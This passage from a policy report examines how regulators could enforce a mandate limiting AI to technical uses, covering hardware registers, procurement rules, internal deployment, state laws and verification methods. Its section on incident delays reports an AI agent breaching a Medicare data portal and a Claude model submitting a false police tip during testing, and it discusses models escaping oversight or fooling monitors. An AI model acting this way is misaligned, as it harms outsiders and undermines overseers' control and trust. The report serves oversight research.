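Three out of four accused operators would be innocent. About 97% of alarms in the study were correct, but more than half of its recordings were of training.

The classifier would still save the regulator a lot of work, since inspectors could visit 40 sites instead of 1,000 and find nearly all the violators. An alarm would justify an inspection but would be weak evidence for a fine. Running the test again would remove many of the false alarms if the errors were random, but they may not be, because an unusual but lawful program would probably look unusual the second time too. The regulator could also require a stronger signal for an alarm, but it would then miss more violators.

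This example assumes that all training at these sites is forbidden, but a technical-only mandate would allow some of it. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 sites are lawfully training scientific models, 10 are training forbidden general models, and 790 are not training anything. The classifier would flag about 198 of the lawful trainers, 10 of the unlawful ones and 24 of the rest. Only about 4% of the flagged sites would be violating the mandate. No improvement in the classifier's accuracy would help much, because even a perfect one would flag all 210 sites that were training, including the 200 lawful ones.

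Both studies tested whether chips were training a model or doing something else, not whether the model handled science or conversation, and there is little reason to expect the same signals to reveal the subject. Many protein models use the transformer, the network design behind most chatbots, and once a developer has turned the data into tokens, the chips perform much the same arithmetic on proteins as on conversation. Signals might distinguish systems whose designs differ. Rahman and Tajdari mention earlier work that told families of running models apart with 87–93% accuracy, though the measurements made the chips take at least 13 times as long. But a network's design is a poor guide to its subject, because developers can train the same design on scientific data or on conversation.

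### Chips that run only approved models

A regulator could approve models in advance instead of trying to tell from the hardware what subject a model is working on. Barnett suggests that if a dangerous model already exists, governments could either look for forbidden kinds of work or verify that chips run only approved models. For a technical-only mandate, the regulator would examine each model once and, if it is approved, add a hash of its weights to a public register. Chips in large clusters would then run only weights whose hash is on the register.

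This approach has several advantages. The protein model would go on the register and run anywhere, while an unapproved chatbot would stay blocked whatever its seller called it. The rule would apply to a developer's own staff as well as its customers, and officials wouldn't have to read anyone's conversations.

The hardware to enforce such conditions isn't ready. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a valid cryptographic license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a version in which a chip whose license has expired drops to 1% of its normal speed. That paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would need about four more years to become widespread enough. It also notes that, as of April 2026, the security features that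 let a chip prove what it is running didn't yet work across several chips at once, which large models require. Until such hardware exists, the MIRI draft would rely mainly on on-site inspectors and would have operators switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

If the coding assistant and the relabeled assistant share weights, the regulator would have to approve both or neither, even with perfect hardware. The regulator could instead register the weights together with a filter and the provider's instructions. The chips would then have to verify the whole service, and the provider would need a new approval whenever it changed a sentence of the instructions.

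A model's weights change with every update during training, so no register can list them in advance. Developers would need separate clusters that could run unapproved models, and their staff could query a partly trained general model there for as long as the project lasted.

The rule would also have to cover many machines. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A register enforced only in large data centers would restrict the companies that serve millions of people, but a small companion service could move to a few chips of its own and keep using a published general model. To prevent that, the regulator would have to monitor small clusters in universities, hospitals and film studios, most of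 which have nothing to do with chatbots.

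## Government purchasing rules

A government can also restrict AI by writing conditions into its purchasing contracts. A vendor that wants the sale has to accept them and supply whatever information the agency asks for. The effect depends largely on whether the conditions cover only the product or the whole firm.

Under a product rule, agencies may buy only technical systems. A department could buy the protein model, or a coding assistant that declines personal conversation, but not a general chatbot. The seller of the relabeled assistant could add a topic filter for its government customers and keep selling the unfiltered version to everyone else. The in-house model isn't for sale, so the rule doesn't affect it.

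Under a supplier rule, agencies buy only from firms that neither sell nor use restricted systems. To keep its government business, the seller of the relabeled assistant would have to withdraw its general chatbot everywhere, and a developer with a restricted in-house model would have to stop using it. But the rule would also burden firms that nobody is worried about. For example, the protein model's developer would lose eligibility if its personnel department used an ordinary chatbot to draft letters.

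### What agencies ask AI vendors for

US federal rules on buying AI mostly apply to the product being bought. According to a letter from the Department of Energy (2026), they stem from two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. A third, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), followed in December. It requires agencies to write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into new contracts for large language models. Neither principle concerns technical-only AI, but a mandate for it could use the same paperwork.

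Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask for the standing instructions given to the model, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made.

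Information about an assistant's instructions, filters and reseller changes would be the most useful for a technical-only rule, because these can differ between two assistants with identical weights. An agency could review this information and then test the product from its own accounts. It would learn much less about how well the underlying model predicts people, because model cards only summarize the training and OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as weights, where possible.

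M-26-04 exempts national security systems, as well as models that agencies obtain under free open-source licenses. It also exempts AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administration, which is the kind of use a supplier rule would cover. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, has written a separate AI clause. The law firm PilieroMazza says the June 2026 draft applied only to GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data. GSA issued the clause on October 1, before formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles 2026).

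The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that an earlier draft would have required a 200-person company selling a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs to certify that the developer of the underlying model also complied. The company's only agreement with that developer might be a standard online contract that it can't negotiate. Any technical-only clause would create the same problem, because such a company would have no way to find out what text the model was trained on.

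### Section 889 and firms that use forbidden equipment

Congress has already enacted a supplier rule for telecommunications in Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Part A bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Part B, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from contracting with any firm that uses this equipment as a substantial or essential component of a system, or as critical technology.

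An interim rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08; Introduction* (Federal Register, 2020), gives the details of Part B. Part B applies even if a firm's use of the equipment is unrelated to its federal work. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) gives the example of a contractor whose office in Thailand uses Huawei equipment. Agencies may not contract with that contractor without a waiver, even if it complies everywhere else.

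The prohibition binds only the company that signs the contract. It doesn't cover subcontractors, and in 2020 officials were still considering whether to extend it to the signer's American parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. A technical-only mandate would need that extension from the start. Otherwise a developer could sell technical systems to the government through a subsidiary and keep its general model in the parent company.

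#### Reasonable inquiry

Before bidding, a firm must make a "reasonable inquiry" and state whether it uses the equipment. The inquiry covers information the firm already has, mainly records of who made or supplied its equipment. The firm doesn't have to commission an audit. If the inquiry finds nothing, the firm may declare that it doesn't use the equipment.

The same standard would work unevenly for AI. A contractor's invoices would show that it subscribes to ChatGPT, but probably not which model is inside its payroll software. A contractor that developed its own model would have records of it and couldn't plead ignorance, but it could argue that the model isn't a restricted system. Section 889 largely avoids such arguments by naming five companies. Officials could publish a list of restricted models under an AI mandate, but the list would omit any models they didn't know about.

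The government estimated that Part B would cost the public at least $12 billion in its first year. About $11 billion of this was for paperwork, assuming 102,792 contractors would each spend three hours on each of 378 declarations. Officials expected annual declarations to reduce the burden later. They lacked the information to estimate the cost of replacing equipment. They also expected some contractors to leave the federal market.

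#### What is known about compliance

No public data appears to show how many contractors comply with Part B. Agencies sometimes rely on the seller's word. *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* (Washington Technology, 2023) describes a computer purchase in which the Department of Veterans Affairs accepted self-certification, and two rival bidders complained that it hadn't investigated the products. Agencies do enforce Part B at least occasionally. PubKGroup, which covers contract law, reports that one agency disqualified a bidder, the QED Group, for using covered equipment. A court then sided with the firm, which had a waiver.

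The evidence is better for equipment that agencies use themselves. *Telecommunications* (GAO, 2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined six departments. In 2019, a Pentagon inventory found more than 300 of the five companies' video surveillance devices on the department's network. In December 2025, a scan of the network's perimeter found three covered devices of any kind. Four other departments found none on their networks, and the Department of Energy found one possible case. This suggests that a purchasing ban can work when officials can identify the product, although the two Pentagon searches used different methods.

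The recent searches covered only the five named companies, because no authoritative list of their subsidiaries and affiliates exists. They could also miss "white-labeling", in which another company puts its own brand on the equipment. Aventura, an American firm, sold Chinese-made surveillance equipment as its own and pleaded guilty in 2024. The Treasury learned only through a criminal investigation that some of its cameras were white-labeled. White-labeling is easier with AI, since a reseller can rename a rented model without touching any hardware.

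### Penalties for a false certification

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If a developer falsely certifies that it uses no restricted AI, and the certification is material to the government's decision to pay, its later invoices can count as false claims.

Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and typically receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record 1,297 such suits that year. More than $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments came from health care, so the total is a poor guide to what the government would recover from AI contractors.

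Cybersecurity cases are closer to a technical-only mandate because they also concern practices inside a firm that the buyer can't easily see. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over alleged security weaknesses in systems it sold to the government. According to the National Law Review, the government maintained that the claims were false whether or not any breach had occurred, and the former Illumina director who brought the suit was to receive $1.9 million. The law firm Hogan Lovells counts seven cybersecurity settlements in 2025 and says the Justice Department relies mainly on whistleblowers' suits.

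By the same reasoning, the government would have to prove that the developer used a restricted AI system and knowingly said it hadn't, but not that the system had manipulated anyone. An engineer who works with the in-house model every day could supply that evidence and would have a financial reason to do so.

The word "knowingly" gives firms a defense when the rule is vague. An article from the American Bar Association notes that the Section 889 regulations leave unclear how much checking a firm must do. A developer could likewise say it honestly misunderstood "human-facing system". The government could make this defense harder to use by asking plain factual questions, such as whether the firm runs any model that writes English.

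OMB has also told agencies to label the requirements in M-26-04 as material to eligibility and payment. OMB says the label is meant to help agencies end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label would probably also help the government in a False Claims Act case, though it wouldn't settle materiality.

Damages depend on the size of the federal contract, not on what the firm earns from the forbidden product. On a $200 million contract, tripled damages could reach $600 million if a court treated the whole price as the loss. If a developer sells its assistant to agencies at a nominal price to win users, even tripled damages would be very small.

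### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government purchasing can also encourage wider use of AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

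Hegseth issued the designations under two different laws, which led to separate court cases. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one.

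The appeals court's majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

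Mass surveillance is a way of assessing people, so a technical-only mandate would forbid one of the uses that the Pentagon refused to rule out. GSA sought similar freedom for civilian agencies in a March 2026 draft clause, which would have let the government use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", overriding the vendor's own safety policies. GSA retreated from this in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In late October it expanded an agreement that gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude usage, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. A technical-only purchasing rule would therefore rely on enforcement by agencies that want general-purpose AI and are negotiating for more freedom to use it.

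The court cases also suggest that a government should adopt a supplier rule through a statute that applies to every AI vendor. Such a statute would probably be easier to defend than an order aimed at a company that had just refused the government's terms. Congress enacted Part B as a general condition for contractors. Hegseth's blocked order was one official's action against one company, and it went even further than Part B by covering all business with Anthropic.

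### What a developer loses by refusing

A developer can escape either kind of rule by declining the contract. Whether it does so depends on how much of its business requires the government's approval. Let $s$ be the share of its revenue that it would lose by refusing, and $r$ the share that it would lose by giving up restricted systems. If both kinds of business are equally profitable, the developer complies only when

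$$s > r.$$

Reliable figures on the government's share of leading developers' revenue are hard to find, so any estimate of $s$ is rough. For a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $200 million contract like Anthropic's would be worth 1% of revenue, even if the government paid it all in one year. At that share, a firm would accept a supplier rule only if it earned less than 1% of its revenue from restricted systems, so a company whose main product is a general assistant would refuse.

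A company that loses the government as a customer can also lose other customers. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It has a reason to give a high figure in a lawsuit, and some of the loss may come from damage to its reputation. But even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the value of the contract.

A close copy of Part B would apply this wider pressure deliberately, by barring every federal contractor from using restricted assistants. Even developers that sell nothing to the government would then lose customers among roughly 100,000 firms. But those firms could decline federal work, and giving up general assistants might cost them more than replacing routers. Agencies would face higher prices and fewer bidders, and would probably start granting waivers.

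Purchasing rules give the government the most leverage where it is the main customer, as it presumably is for software that assesses prisoners, asylum seekers or people claiming benefits. Vendors of this software have few other buyers, and a simple product rule would be enough to stop agencies from buying it.

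## Use inside the developer's own organization

When a developer keeps a general model for its own staff, officials have no customer complaints or advertising to review, and inspectors can't sign up for an account. Outsiders can sometimes detect the chips and electricity the model uses. But workload classification can at best show that the chips are training or running a model, not whether staff are using it to design batteries or to work out how to win over a skeptical regulator.

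A technical-only mandate would probably make in-house use more common, since a firm that has to withdraw its assistant from sale can keep using it internally.

### What developers gain from their own models

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the most advanced future AI systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. Staff can use a model as soon as it works, without waiting for a launch or pre-release government approval. A model that speeds up AI research is also worth most to a company that does AI research.

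Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's new code in September, and that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The second figure probably exaggerates the gain, because more code isn't the same as more progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI used in research and development, and this estimate seems a better guide. Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

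These figures don't separate released models from unreleased ones. Some results, such as OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture, come only from unreleased models. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they didn't name the algorithms. The public learned what these models could do when the companies decided to announce it.

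Gains on this scale make internal use harder to deter than sales, and it is also much harder to detect. The hypothetical firm with a turnover of €20 billion would gain €350 million by selling a forbidden assistant. If it also spends €5 billion a year on research, and an in-house model makes that research 20% more productive, the model is worth about €1 billion a year to the firm. A fine of €1.4 billion would deter a year of such use only if the chance of having to pay it were above 71%, compared with 25% for the sale.

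Besides research, a company could use a model internally to study its customers' behavior, or to adjust what a platform shows people so that they stay longer. The model would then be influencing millions of people who had never talked to it, and a rule that covered only chatbots would not apply.

### The research exclusion in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." Lenhart, Adams and colleagues reproduce the wording in an Aspen Digital guide to legal definitions of AI. The word "before" suggests that legislators expected these models to be released eventually. But a developer that never plans to release a model could argue that the exclusion never ends.

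The European Commission limits that argument by counting some internal use as placing a model on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that this applies if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An in-house model that writes most of the code for a company's products would probably meet the first condition, and one that screens job applicants in Paris would meet the second.

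A model that only helps to design its successor is a harder case. The developer could say that this is research and that no current product depends on it. It could also keep two copies of the same weights, use one for product code and the other for research, and claim the exclusion for the second. This form of relabeling would require only an entry in the company's records, not a change in marketing.

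*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments for and against the Act covering internal use, and leaves the question open. Until a court decides, developers have some reason to be careful, because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can foresee that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. That notice could alert officials early to a large in-house model, but a developer that relies on the research exclusion might not send it.

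### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing serious risks. The laws require developers to give officials some information about internal use, but none of them restricts what a model may learn about people.

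#### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even if they never release it. But a developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model kept in-house never requires a report.

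Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. Their published framework must describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally" and must cover the risk that a model used in-house gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

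These duties are closely related to the safety concern behind a technical-only mandate, because a model that understands its overseers can more easily get around them. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A developer could conclude in good faith that its in-house model poses no such risk and say nothing about how well the model predicts the staff's behavior.

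The Office of Emergency Services also has to rely on the developer's account, because nothing in the law lets officials test the model themselves. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million. The legislature seems to have been aware of the verification problem, because it told California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, with the aim of making them verifiable by someone other than the developer.

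#### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. CSIS counts the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among several state measures with the same main priorities as rules abroad.

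The Illinois law goes further on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can compare a developer's description of its internal use with its records, which a California official reading a summary can't do. But a yearly audit is infrequent for this purpose, because a developer's internal use could change substantially between audits. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

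### Federal proposals

The Sanders–Casar bill covers internal use most broadly, since it would forbid even possessing a prohibited system. A ban on possession would be useful in a technical-only mandate, because a prosecutor who found a restricted model's weights on a company's servers wouldn't have to show that anyone had used them. It would also bar a company from withdrawing an assistant from sale but keeping it for its staff.

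Sanders and Casar propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. As Reason points out, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an executive who avoided asking what the research department was running might still be at risk. The new agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including training, but the sponsors' summary doesn't explain how the agency would find a system that its developer had not declared.

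The draft SAFE AI Act is more practical because it would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal deployment. But it is hard to decide when internal deployment begins. Engineers run a model constantly during training to check its progress, and they may test it by asking it to fix some of their own code. A developer could describe six months of such work as evaluation. The act would need to define a clear starting point, such as the first day anyone uses the model's output for anything other than judging the model.

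Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. This matters for in-house models because outsiders harmed by one have no contract with the developer. But they could sue only if they knew whose model had harmed them.

Some outside scrutiny may come before Congress passes any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. As with the Illinois audits, how useful these audits are for an in-house model depends on whether the auditors are allowed to see how staff use it.

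### How late outsiders learn of incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to the technology publication Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

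In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic published a report on October 9, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

The Philadelphia case arose inside Anthropic, which disclosed it in a report on unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that the case occurred during testing. It is less clear whether the agent in the Medicare case was being tested or doing ordinary work for OpenAI, so that case is weaker evidence about internal use.

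Both systems left traces on other people's computers, and the owners still took months to find out what had happened. A model that misleads an engineer in a private conversation leaves no trace outside the company, so outsiders would probably learn of it even later, if at all.

California's reporting deadlines would probably not have helped. METR's *frontier ai regulations*, a guide to the rules, lists a deadline of 15 days for most critical safety incidents and 24 hours for those that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Neither a breached portal with minor effects nor a false tip seems to qualify. The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers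 the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has longer to report.

In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for examination of models before both internal and external use. The companies can reply that they have published reports on their own failures, which few industries do unless the law requires it. The groups call recent voluntary commitments a step forward, but one limited to what the companies allow. That description fits the Philadelphia case, in which the police depended on Anthropic to find the false tip and tell them about it.

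### Ways to check from inside

A regulator that can't observe internal use from outside has to get information from the company's people, premises or records. Scher (2026), lead author on the MIRI draft treaty, catalogs 28 methods for doing this in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which examines how governments could verify an international ban on certain AI research. Eight of the methods target secret projects, twelve target organizations that have declared themselves, five target chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

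Scher's purpose differs from that of a technical-only mandate, and in one place is nearly the opposite. To keep AI systems from automating AI research, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data, which would rule out the coding assistant and still allow an AI marriage counselor. But many of the methods work for any rule about what happens inside a company.

#### Whistleblowers and interviews

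Scher ranks whistleblowing among the most effective ways to detect secret projects, and among the easiest to set up. The template is a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which protects informants' anonymity and pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a fine of €1.4 billion would bring an informant between €140 million and €420 million. A fine of $1 million would bring at most $300,000, which might not make up for a lost career.

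How well this works against the in-house model depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The formula used for test purchases then gives a chance of at least one report of more than 99% if 500 employees know, and about 18% if 20 know. The formula assumes that people decide independently. Colleagues who own shares in the same company and believe in its work may well all stay silent, so the true chance is probably lower.

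Employees also have to recognize a violation. Staff who use a general model every day might see nothing wrong with it, particularly if the company calls it a research tool. Scher therefore suggests that officials teach researchers what the rules forbid and how to report violations.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers but offers them no reward. Its protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on the company's response to their report. A programmer who only uses the in-house model is not covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

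Interviews don't depend on anyone volunteering information. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question facility staff. To check how the in-house model is used, an inspector could separately ask ten employees which model they used the day before and what for, then compare their answers. Such plain questions leave less room for dispute over what "human-facing system" means. Scher also considers lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency require lie detector tests for all staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, so a bad result could at most justify further investigation.

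#### Resident auditors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher proposes something similar for organizations likely to carry out forbidden research, and the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would have a comparable position.

A resident auditor could restore much of the access a regulator loses when a product leaves the market. Using an ordinary employee's login, the auditor could describe a divorce to the in-house model and save the reply, as an inspector can with a public chatbot. The same calculations for repeated attempts would apply. Because the developer might give the auditor a filtered version, the auditor should sometimes test the model from a randomly chosen employee's computer.

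The United States has only about five frontier laboratories, so placing ten auditors at each would take 50 people, which a government could easily afford. These auditors would not cover the many other companies that can run a published general model on a few of their own chips. Auditors who spend years in the same building may also come to see its routines as normal. Rotating them would reduce this, but each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works.

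#### Records and code

Instead of stationing auditors at the company, a regulator could require it to keep records and hand over selected ones on request. Scher lists meeting notes, code changes and records of what the chips were doing, and suggests checking them against things outsiders can verify, such as product releases. Companies would find this more acceptable than a resident auditor, but the evidence is weaker because they write the records themselves.

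For the in-house model, the most useful record would be a log of every request. An inspector could compare the log with the computing power used to run models. If the chips did ten times as much work as the logged requests needed, the company would have to explain the difference. The comparison would not reveal a small number of unlogged conversations, which could be the ones about people.

Reading all this material by hand would take too long, so Scher proposes that an AI system screen code, experiment logs and research documents and pass on only its findings about compliance. Screening would show which internal tools send requests to a general model and whether anyone had loaded a collection of private messages for training. It would miss an employee who types a question into a chat window, so the regulator would also need classifiers that read requests and replies. Many AI companies already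 use such classifiers to catch misuse. Scher expects that adding a forbidden category would be fairly easy but proving to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything would be hard.

Outsiders would also need to know that the screening system ran every time and that nobody had tricked it. To judge whether a document is about influencing people, the system has to understand people fairly well, so a technical-only mandate would probably restrict the screening system itself. The mandate would then need an exception to allow screening.

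The table lists some of Scher's other methods, with a precedent for each method and a judgment of how well the method would work on the in-house model.

| Method | Precedent | Likely result for the in-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions | Executives' certification of financial reports | Cheap, but a dishonest firm can choose loyal signers |
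| Registration of research plans in advance | Ethics review of research on human subjects | Prevents honest mistakes and makes it harder to plead a misunderstanding later |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Corporate security software | Shows which model the staff consult, unless they use another device |
| Secure workplaces without personal devices | Rooms for handling classified information | Makes evasion harder, at a high cost to the staff |
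| Inspections at short notice, with no right to refuse | Chemical Weapons Convention, though no country has used the right | Could find the weights if inspectors know where to look |

Signed statements would work much like purchasing certifications, but would also bind firms that don't sell to the government. Their main value may be that each signer becomes another potential witness.

### Privacy and trade secrets

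Several of these methods would expose people who have done nothing wrong. Employees ask an internal assistant about an illness or a conflict with a manager, and a complete log would include these questions. Officials would then have their own AI read them to enforce a rule meant to keep AI from learning about people. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the restrictions badly.

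A resident auditor would also create a considerable risk for companies, because the auditor would see unreleased models and research plans that competitors and foreign governments would pay a great deal for. Each additional person with access could leak them, and no mandate could control a general model once it was stolen. Scher proposes automating the review and involving a person only when the software flags something. This protects secrets better, but the result then depends on software that both the company and the government have to trust.

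To protect secrets, California allows only officials with a specific need to know to read reports on internal use, and it exempts those reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, using anonymized, combined information. These limits make developers more willing to write frankly, but they also prevent journalists and outside researchers from checking a developer's account of its in-house model, so nearly all the scrutiny depends on a few officials.

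Whistleblowing intrudes least on privacy of all the methods here, because whistleblowers report only what they think is wrong. But it may become less useful as internal use grows. Scher notes that most AI research still needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems can do the research themselves. A project that now takes 500 people might then take 20. In the earlier example, that would cut the yearly chance of a report from over 99% to about 18%.

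The remaining staff could also work on hardware that inspectors don't know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for verification, and cites Barnett's study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of those methods using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A company could keep a cluster that small in an ordinary office.

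## Using several levers together

A developer that faces a single rule will look for what the rule doesn't cover. If a product ban takes its chatbot off the market, it can keep the model for its own staff. If a rule caps training compute, it can train a smaller model with better methods, or let a finished model work longer on each question. If a data rule forbids conversations and novels, it can have an older chatbot write the training text.

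Scher makes a similar point about halting AI development altogether. Progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data, so a lasting halt would have to limit all three, or gains in one would offset limits on another. A technical-only mandate can't fully copy this approach because it would let research on algorithms continue.

A firm usually has to give something up to get around a rule. If it stops selling a model and uses it only internally, for example, it loses the sales. A second lever can increase that loss or remove the benefit of avoiding the first rule. A data rule applies to a model's weights whether or not anyone sells the model, so the firm can't avoid it by withdrawing the product. A register of large clusters would show that the chips were still in use after the withdrawal.

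The levers also need common definitions. If a licensing office classifies a system as technical and a data auditor classifies it as general, the developer will cite whichever decision suits it. A single register listing each model's weights, training records and license would at least make these contradictions easy to find.

### A chain of evidence

To prove a violation from start to finish, a regulator has to know which chips exist, what they ran, what data they used, which weights resulted, and who used those weights. Missing information early in this sequence can make later evidence useless. For example, an excellent audit of a developer's data proves little if the developer trained its real model on chips the regulator didn't know about.

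Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in much the same way. A verifier has to establish that developers describe their declared work accurately, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. A developer that wants to cheat needs to get past only the weakest of these checks, so the chance of catching it is roughly

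$$p = \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4),$$

where each $p_i$ is the chance that one check would catch a violation aimed at it. If three of the checks work 90% of the time and the search for hidden data centers works 20% of the time, a well-informed cheat builds a hidden data center and faces a 20% risk. Better data audits would not change that.

When several methods target the same point, one can catch violations that another misses. Two independent methods that each catch half of violations will together catch 75%. In the earlier example of a valuable in-house model, the fine deterred the firm only if its chance of paying was above 71%, so two such methods would barely deter it, and only if the regulator won nearly every case. Real methods are rarely independent, because the same few loyal employees might be able to defeat both.

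### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues call a group of similar methods a "layer" if it could cover all four points when fully developed. They identify six layers and drew on 18 expert interviews to look for weaknesses.

| Layer | How it works | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code, data and weights they used | Chips that their own owners can't tamper with |
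| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Better analysis and, for the strongest version, redesigned hardware around the chips |
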